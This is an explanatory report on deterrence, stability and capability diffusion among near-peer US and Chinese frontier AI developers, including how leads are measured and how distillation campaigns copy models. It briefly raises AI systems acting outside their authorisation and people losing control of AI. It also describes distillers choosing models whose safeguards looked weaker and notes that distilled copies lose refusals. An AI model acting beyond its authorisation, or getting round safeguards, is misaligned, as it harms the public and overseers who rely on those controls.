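# Deterrence and stability among several advanced AI developers with no dominant leader

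## Several developers near the frontier: the situation and the basic concepts

Several companies in the United States and China train AI systems of similar capability, and none has stayed ahead for long. Researchers who study deterrence and stability among such developers examine what this situation tends to produce, particularly whether it makes the competitors cautious or careless. Their main concepts come from the Cold War, when strategists worked out why two states with nuclear weapons might not attack each other. These concepts need some adjustment for AI because there are more competitors, most are private companies, and an AI system's abilities are much harder to measure than a missile arsenal.

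A developer is an organisation that trains the most advanced AI systems, usually a company. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given date, and near-peer developers are close enough in capability that their order could change within months. Governments care about that order mainly because AI development may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then perhaps to superintelligence. On most definitions, AGI means a system that matches people across a very wide range of valuable tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

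### Who is near the frontier

In late 2026 the leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships released within a ten-day span in November: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI and three members of Google's Gemini 4 family. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the year to 18 November. Meta's place is less secure than the others', and TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运* names xAI, since merged with the rocket company SpaceX, as the fourth American leader instead of Meta. The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi K3) and Zhipu (maker of GLM 5.3). In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of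 the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Amazon and Microsoft may join the list, since Shivam's *AI in 2026* (2026) reports that both now build their own models.

### Companies and states

These developers compete on two layers, and the word "deterrence" means rather different things on each.

On the company layer, the rivals are subject to the same government. Anthropic cannot lawfully break into OpenAI's data centres or threaten its engineers, and if it tried, American police and courts would deal with it. It can, however, offer customers something better or cheaper. With Fable 5.2, for instance, Anthropic cut the price of its top model by a fifth, to $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). Eight days later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale at the same rates, according to TecAdmin's figures.

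States have no police force above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, but law still applies to them. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, notes that a preemptive war, begun because the enemy is about to strike, may be legal, whereas a preventive war, begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, usually is not. A state that decides to attack anyway has the means to do so. Mueller lists missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and the possible targets include laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies and individual researchers.

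Most of those targets belong to companies, so the two layers overlap. Two governments may threaten each other over the AI conduct of a private firm, which may have its own timetable. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries that this arrangement weakens the signals states send one another and allows a company's mistake to start an escalation that no government chose. Mueller raises a related concern that leaders in Beijing might not believe Washington could control an AGI built by an American laboratory. The relationship between an American and a Chinese company fits neither layer neatly, because they share no government and neither has an army. Mueller allows in a footnote that his analysis could extend even to AI companies attacking their commercial rivals, though the cases he works through all concern states.

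### How a threat deters

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished defence, which fends off an attack by strength, from deterrence, which makes someone afraid to start one. Prison can illustrate both. A prison meant to keep criminals off the streets succeeds when its cells are full, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds when they are empty.

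The two main ways to deter an act are punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for whoever commits the act, and the penalty can be unrelated to the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. For an AI developer, denial might mean hardened data centres, good computer security, or spare capacity in an allied country. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study, reports a long-standing view, dating to Glenn Snyder's 1959 work, that denial is the more effective deterrent. An opponent can see defences but has to guess at someone else's intentions to estimate the punishment. However, denial is expensive, because the defender has to pay for it in advance and an attacker can look for the one place left unprotected.

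A simple inequality shows how the pieces fit together. Let *B* be what an attacker would gain from success, compared with leaving things as they are, and *p* the chance of success. Let *c* be the cost of mounting the attack, *R* the harm that retaliation would do, and *q* the chance that retaliation follows. Attacking then pays if

*p* × *B* > *c* + *q* × *R*.

Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *R* or *q*. Mueller adds reassurance and reward as a further approach, which lowers *B* because an attacker gains less by overturning a situation that is more tolerable.

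Suppose success is worth 100 to an attacker, and an intrusion into a rival's computers costs 1 and works one time in twenty. The expected gain is 5, so without retaliation the attempt is worth making even though it nearly always fails. This is why Mueller cautions, in Kreps and colleagues, that denial depends on attacks not being cheap, and some attacks on AI would be very cheap. The prospect of retaliation that would cause the attacker a loss of 40 would deter him only if he thought it more than 10 per cent likely. An attacker who expects to remain anonymous may well think it less likely than that.

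Leaders don't actually use such a formula. *What Deters and Why* stresses that decisions for war tend to emerge over months, and that a deterrent works only through the perceptions of the state it is meant to deter. Its standard example is Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war against very poor odds. Leaders who find the alternatives to war intolerable may discount a threat that looks overwhelming to outsiders.

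### What the other side has to believe

A threat requires capability, meaning that whoever makes it must be able to carry it out. It also requires credibility, which is harder to achieve because punishing a powerful rival usually hurts the punisher too. Nuclear threats deter despite this problem because even a small chance of catastrophe weighs heavily. However, nobody expects a nuclear response to provocations below some level, and Mueller points out that neither side is likely to know that level in advance.

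The other side must also recognise the line it is not to cross. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates the problem with a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, which puts no more of him in the water. Then he starts wading, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls this salami tactics. AI progress lends itself to these tactics because capability tends to rise gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles. But a sharp line also shows an opponent exactly how far he can safely go.

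People most often forget the last requirement, assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also believes that he won't be shot if he stops. If he expects to be shot anyway, the threat gives him a reason to fire first. Schelling makes this point about surprise attack. An enemy who thinks he will be attacked regardless has more incentive to launch the attack that the threat was meant to prevent, and to launch it sooner.

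Schelling also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, the use of threats to make somebody act. An order to "stay where you are" needs no deadline or further explanation, but an order to "go back" raises the questions of how far and by when. The side demanding action also usually has to start hurting the other before anyone takes the demand seriously. The distinction matters for AI because every developer listed above is already training models. A warning against some future project is deterrence, but a demand that a rival state halt a training run in progress is compellence, which Schelling considered harder to achieve.

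### The nuclear model

Writers on AI borrow most heavily from the idea of a second strike. A state has a second-strike capability when enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to devastate the attacker. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a commentary on a book by Schelling, explains why this matters with the example of two gunslingers. Whoever shoots first lives, so each must fire as soon as he thinks the other is about to, or thinks the other expects him to. The meeting will probably end in bloodshed even if neither man wanted it. If each could still kill the other after being hit, neither would gain by shooting first, and both could wait to see whether an alarm was false.

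Mutual nuclear deterrence relies on the fear of retaliation, though retaliation would save no one once an attack had begun. Counterintuitively, submarines that hide missiles make the balance more stable, while an effective shield over one side's cities could destabilize it, because that side could then attack without fearing retaliation. Mueller suspects that the nuclear case may be unique in this respect, since a few warheads do enormous damage and missile defence is physically difficult.

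In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, Joseph Nye objected to applying the nuclear model of deterrence to computer attacks. He argued that much behaviour in cyberspace is closer to crime, which states only partly succeed in deterring. To punishment and denial he added two other means of deterrence, norms and "entanglement", meaning mutual dependence that causes an attack to harm the attacker too. If he is right, states with advanced AI could deter each other from bombing but routinely fail to deter computer intrusions.

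The second strike also helps define "decisive strategic advantage" fairly exactly, as a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including armed states. A company that captured nine tenths of the AI market would not have such an advantage. Nor would a state with a far larger economy than its rivals, if those rivals could still destroy its cities. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage would replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. They cite fears that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks decoys and other countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even if Fearon is correct, a government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack to prevent it.

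### Three meanings of stability

In writing on international security, relations between states are generally called stable when no state gains by attacking. Discussions of AI add two conditions. The first is that no developer gains by cutting safety, which includes testing, security and the time spent studying a system before release. Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues, sees the incentive to cut safety as a real weakness of the present competition. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. The second condition is that no developer pulls far ahead of the others, which are now near-peers.

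A situation can be stable with respect to attack and the order of the competitors but unstable with respect to safety. Suppose two equally capable American companies each have a finished model and plan to test it for eight weeks. Releasing after four weeks would win customers from a rival that waited and avoid losing customers to one that did not. As long as customers reward speed more than they punish faults, each company does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early. Neither has attacked the other or pulled ahead, but the public gets two models with half the planned testing.

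### Two expectations

Without a dominant developer, uncertainty may make governments more cautious. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect even a temporary lead to come with so much doubt about its extent and durability that drastic action loses much of its appeal. A government could not be sure that a bid for dominance would succeed, or that attacking a rival's AI programme would gain it anything lasting. Kreps, however, thinks this uncertainty is the most likely source of miscalculation.

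The rival expectation is a series of accidents. An accident here means serious harm that no developer or user intended, including harm done by an AI system acting outside its authorisation. Close competitors cut corners because they would fall behind if they slowed down. Because many of them do so at once, accidents recur, and they grow worse as the systems become more capable. Brundage argues along these lines, and Rendall and colleagues extend the argument to the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether.

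The restraint argument is mostly about attacks by states, and the accident argument begins with safety at companies, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other. Governments might continue to refrain from attacking each other's data centres while companies in their countries had repeated accidents.

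## How leads are measured and how quickly they have been lost

Whether frontier developers are near-peers depends on how one measures the distance between them. A time lag is how long a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. A capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's on the same day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives both for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier, so its time lag was 3.4 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the leader, scored 60, a capability gap of nine points.

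A developer or state considering a slowdown needs to know the lag, because the lag limits how long it can pause before a rival draws level. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. A state defending its networks against a rival's AI cares more about the gap in capability, since the outcome depends on what each side's systems can do at the time.

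### Index points and task lengths

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One benchmark can't track progress for long, because at first nearly every model fails it and later nearly every model passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, therefore combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses all the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

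Such points are hard to picture, but a related scale shows what they mean in practice. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability, and every additional 200 points of capability multiply the odds of success by about three. In CAISI's tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

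METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability in units of human working time. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may finish them in minutes. Horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so it is natural to state the gap between two of them as a ratio.

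### Converting a lag into a gap

If the best score on an index rises by *r* points a year, a follower *L* months behind is

*r* × *L* / 12

points behind. A lag of four months at 14 to 15 points a year comes to about 5 points. For time horizons, let *D* be the number of months in which horizons double. The leader's horizon is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's.

Estimates of the doubling time *D* range from about seven months for the period since 2019 to 89 days for models since 2024. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a four-month lag makes the leader's horizon 1.5 times as long as the follower's. The factor rises to 2 with a doubling every four months and to 2.6 with one every 89 days. At the 89-day rate, a follower whose model manages one-hour tasks faces a leader whose model manages tasks of more than two and a half hours. The same lag means a wider gap when progress is faster,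 so a rival that stays four months behind can still become less able to defend itself.

Converting a gap in points into a lag in time assumes that both developers are improving at the same speed. Researchers usually measure the lag as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower gains 10, and the gap is 5 points. The leader passed the follower's current level four months ago, but the follower will need six months to reach the leader's current level. If the follower is improving more slowly than the leader, the measured lag underestimates how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now.

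The size of a measured lead also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones. They found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, but the simple conversion from months to points gives a gap of only 5.

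Their method accounts for most of the difference. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so a model that was probably worse could pass as having caught up. When they required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the frontier model's, the lag grew to six months, which converts to 7 or 7.5 points. That is close to the 8 points they measured, which has an uncertainty range of 7 to 11.

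### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI puts their median time in the lead at about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this record as the lead changing hands 17 times. That exaggerates the turnover among companies, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own older ones. Its o1-mini and then o1 led for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025. On the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's models also held first place from 10 June 2025 until June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

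OpenAI's margin that year was sometimes too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro by half a point, although the uncertainty around each score is several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

Past rankings can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new benchmarks entered the index in July. In the table that Edwards and Emberson used in May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6 points, enough to have led for two weeks in February and March. A later table gives it 155.1, so on those figures it never led. The top spot also changed after ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's later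 figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

Frequent changes in first place might reflect only the timing of releases. For example, two equal developers could each improve by 15 points a year and release a model every four months, with one company's releases falling midway between the other's. Each release would then beat the rival's latest model by 2.5 points, and first place would change hands every two months. This would still happen if one developer had a permanent one-month lead inside its laboratory, because each of the other's releases would be two months newer than the model it had to beat.

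A government watching the rankings could conclude that no developer can hold a lead, even if one company has held a small one all along. The rankings are still evidence against a large lead in released models since early 2024, because a developer six months ahead of its rivals would have stayed in first place through several of their releases.

### How far behind the followers are

Companies from the same country can be as far apart as companies from rival countries. In Epoch AI's table for mid-June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a model at about 161 points. Google and Meta were at about 155, Alibaba at 153.2, Zhipu at 152.7 and xAI at 148.9. Google trailed OpenAI by 6 points, equivalent to about five months, and xAI trailed four Chinese developers.

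The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all released new models that scored higher. Kimi K3 had not become any worse, and the six-place fall does not show how many months behind it was.

Estimates for states compare each country's best model, whichever company made it. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This lag differs from that of open-weight models, though people often confuse the two because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The highest-scoring Chinese model in the June table, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was available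 only through Alibaba's own service.

CAISI estimated a slightly longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report suggested a lag of about two months. DeepSeek's technical paper put it at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were unpublished, so developers could not have prepared for them. The gap between the models depended heavily on the test. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model scored between 96 and 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100. These tests are saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites software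 in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

GLM-5.2 is a useful check on all these methods because several groups tested it within weeks of its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared it with earlier American models overall and on cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own cyber tests, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*. The table below gives the results. Lags in months are calculated from release dates where the testers did not state them. The lag in the last row is counted from the day in November 2025 when Gemini 3 Pro raised the frontier above the score GLM-5.2 later achieved.

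| Who measured it | Ability | Nearest earlier model | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in Clark | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
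| Epoch AI | Epoch index | GPT-5 Pro | About 7 months |

Zhipu's own estimate is the shortest and probably the least reliable, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below even Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The other results differ partly because the lag varies by skill. Two government institutes using different tests agreed on a lag of about four months for cyber tasks, while CAISI found a longer lag overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of open-weight models at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

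Recent trends also differ by skill. The UK institute found that the open-weight lag on cyber tasks had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's broader index, the lag had grown slightly. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months since 2023 and a gap of about 7 points. The early 2026 figures were four months and 8 points.

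A lag of a few months on cyber tasks can still leave a wide gap. In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best American models.

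The difference was larger in a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The institutes call these results preliminary and do not estimate the lag in months. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on a well-guarded target.

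Estimates from the autumn of 2026 conflict. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding from October that the top Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, LiveBench, though only three of the top 15 models on it were Chinese. Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the test are rising, and progress tends to look slow on any test where the leaders are approaching the maximum score.

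Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* forecasts that Chinese models could fall nine months behind American ones as Chinese companies lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is about the average lag since 2023. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model scored 47 points and the best American one 65. That 18-point gap is twice the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 in June, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its method, and the article notes that some of the added tests put Chinese models further behind. Together, the broader tests suggest that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months, with no clear sign yet that the lag is shrinking or growing.

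One way to tell whether a country's lead is changing is to fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers this to comparing single models because one unusually good release affects the result less. The drawback is that a real break in the trend, which is what a rival government would most want to know about, would go unnoticed at first.

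Most of these comparisons also leave out models that developers have not released. Edwards and Emberson warn that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has no score in Epoch AI's table. CAISI did include it in the Chrome test for its assessment of GLM-5.2, where Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent.

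## How frontier capabilities spread from one developer to others

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier, even though the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and American developers publish little about how they train their models. Part of the reason is diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first developer to have it to others. A follower may learn an idea from a paper or a new employee, train on the outputs of a rival's model, or get hold of the model itself. Followers also benefit because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach each year.

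### Papers, rediscovery and staff

A follower can learn a method from a published paper but must still work out the engineering. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every frontier developer has since built on it. The leading companies have become more guarded about what they publish. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or the computing power used to train it, citing competition as one reason.

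A developer can do little to hide the fact that something works, even if it keeps the method secret, and rivals can learn where to look from that fact alone. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published its method. American officials dispute that R1 was the quick independent rediscovery it appears to be. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026, alleges that DeepSeek had used American models to generate training data, including for R1, since at least late 2024. If the allegation is true, R1 was partly copied, and nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much time the copying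 saved.

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from going wrong. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies now compete for the lead. Knowledge can spread this way as quickly as people can change jobs, particularly in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids engineers to take documents, but they still leave with what they remember. Some engineers take documents anyway. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working for companies in China.

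### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of its abilities. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. They can also distill a rival's model using only the answers it gives to any customer, and they may not need very many of them. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek reported that about 800,000 examples produced with R1 were enough to give much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta strong reasoning skills.

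Most of the public evidence of distillation comes from the companies whose models were targeted. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026).

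Anthropic's later figures are far larger. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) identifies campaigns by seven Chinese developers as of September and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are those totals divided by the number of days.

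| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

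These numbers are a rough guide to how much capability was transferred. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them, so part of the traffic served those customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Better detection may also explain some of the growth since February.

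Distillation is fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The three agencies claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 was on the leaderboards in July, so that transfer would have taken only weeks.

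A student model doesn't acquire everything its teacher can do. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 White House memorandum that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He thought they could still appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International. That would help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much closer to the frontier on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks than in CAISI's tests.

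Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't transfer the original model's safeguards. Anthropic concludes from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology work or computer attacks even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either, because general reasoning ability carries over to those subjects. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests therefore has no assurance that a rival's copy will refuse them too.

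The surest protection against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. Safeguards on models that are for sale also have some effect. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It turned instead to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which Anthropic reports Zhipu's employees chose because they judged the safeguards weaker. When several near-peer developers sell models with similar abilities, a follower can copy the one with the weakest safeguards.

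It is unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of those companies' development strategy, but they infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't compare a model trained with the copied material against the same model trained without it, which would test the claim directly. Their chronology is also imprecise, since some of the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled by the middle of 2025 came out only in August and September of that year. Anthropic has both a commercial and a political interest in the matter, because it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. It points out that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, and that observers who don't know about the copying may wrongly conclude from Chinese progress that the controls have failed.

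American officials describe the threat differently. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, warning that distillation could "close the gap". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day of the advisory that companies which distil American models "can never get ahead of us". Both could be right. A developer that relied wholly on copying would always be behind its sources, but one that combined the best skills of several rivals and added its own research might not be.

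### From company dispute to state dispute

Distillation starts as one company breaking another's terms of service and need not involve a state, but states have become involved over 2026. Kratsios promised in his memorandum to share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the distillers to account. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes this as the first major US response. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In September the three agencies said that the Chinese government likely knew of the campaigns.

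The American measures combine denial and punishment. The agencies advise developers to detect suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, which makes copying less likely to succeed. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Bessent threatened to punish copying with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American exports. Anthropic already refuses to sell to companies in China, so a threat to cut off access to Claude would add little, but sanctions could deprive these companies of suppliers and customers elsewhere.

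China's Commerce Ministry called the US allegations groundless, described distillation as common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to deeper unease about China's progress, especially in open models.

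### Open and stolen weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who has the file can run, modify and copy the model without asking its developer. When a developer releases weights openly, everyone gets the full capability at once. The developer can't recall the model if it later proves dangerous, and users can train away its safeguards. Most of the delay comes before release, which is why the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months. After release, the main obstacle is hardware, because the largest models need expensive specialised chips to run at a useful speed.

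Open release also spreads distilled capabilities further. A Chinese company may copy some of an American model's abilities to catch up commercially, then publish its own model's weights to win users. People with no connection to either company can then use capabilities that were once available only to the American company's account holders. Anthropic warned in February that distillation combined with open release would spread capabilities beyond any single government's control.

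Capabilities can also spread through theft of a model's weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. A thief could copy in hours a model that took months to train. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early 2023, when someone posted them publicly within about a week of their release to approved researchers.

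The standard study of how model weights could be stolen is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It identifies 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain weights and defines five security levels, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most determined efforts of the best-resourced states. A developer could therefore be well protected against criminals and still lose its model to a foreign intelligence service.

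There is much less public evidence of theft than of distillation. In September 2026, according to CNN, Google's threat intelligence group described model weights as valuable targets for espionage and extortion and reported that hackers were increasingly going after AI assets. This does not show that any attempts succeeded, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. A single theft would close the gap only until the leader improved its model, unless the thief could steal the next model too or had the researchers and chips to build on the first. But a thief could also obtain a model the leader had never released, which distillation from public products could not provide. A developer that withholds its best model to keep rivals from copying it therefore depends more on its computer security.

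### Falling compute requirements

A follower can catch up to a given level even if nobody leaks anything to it in particular, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Suppose a leader uses an amount *C* of computation to train a model today. If algorithmic efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years anyone using the latest methods needs only *C* / *g*^*t* to train an equally capable model. A follower with 1/*R* of the leader's training compute can afford that when *g*^*t* = *R*, which means after

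*t* = ln *R* / ln *g*

years.

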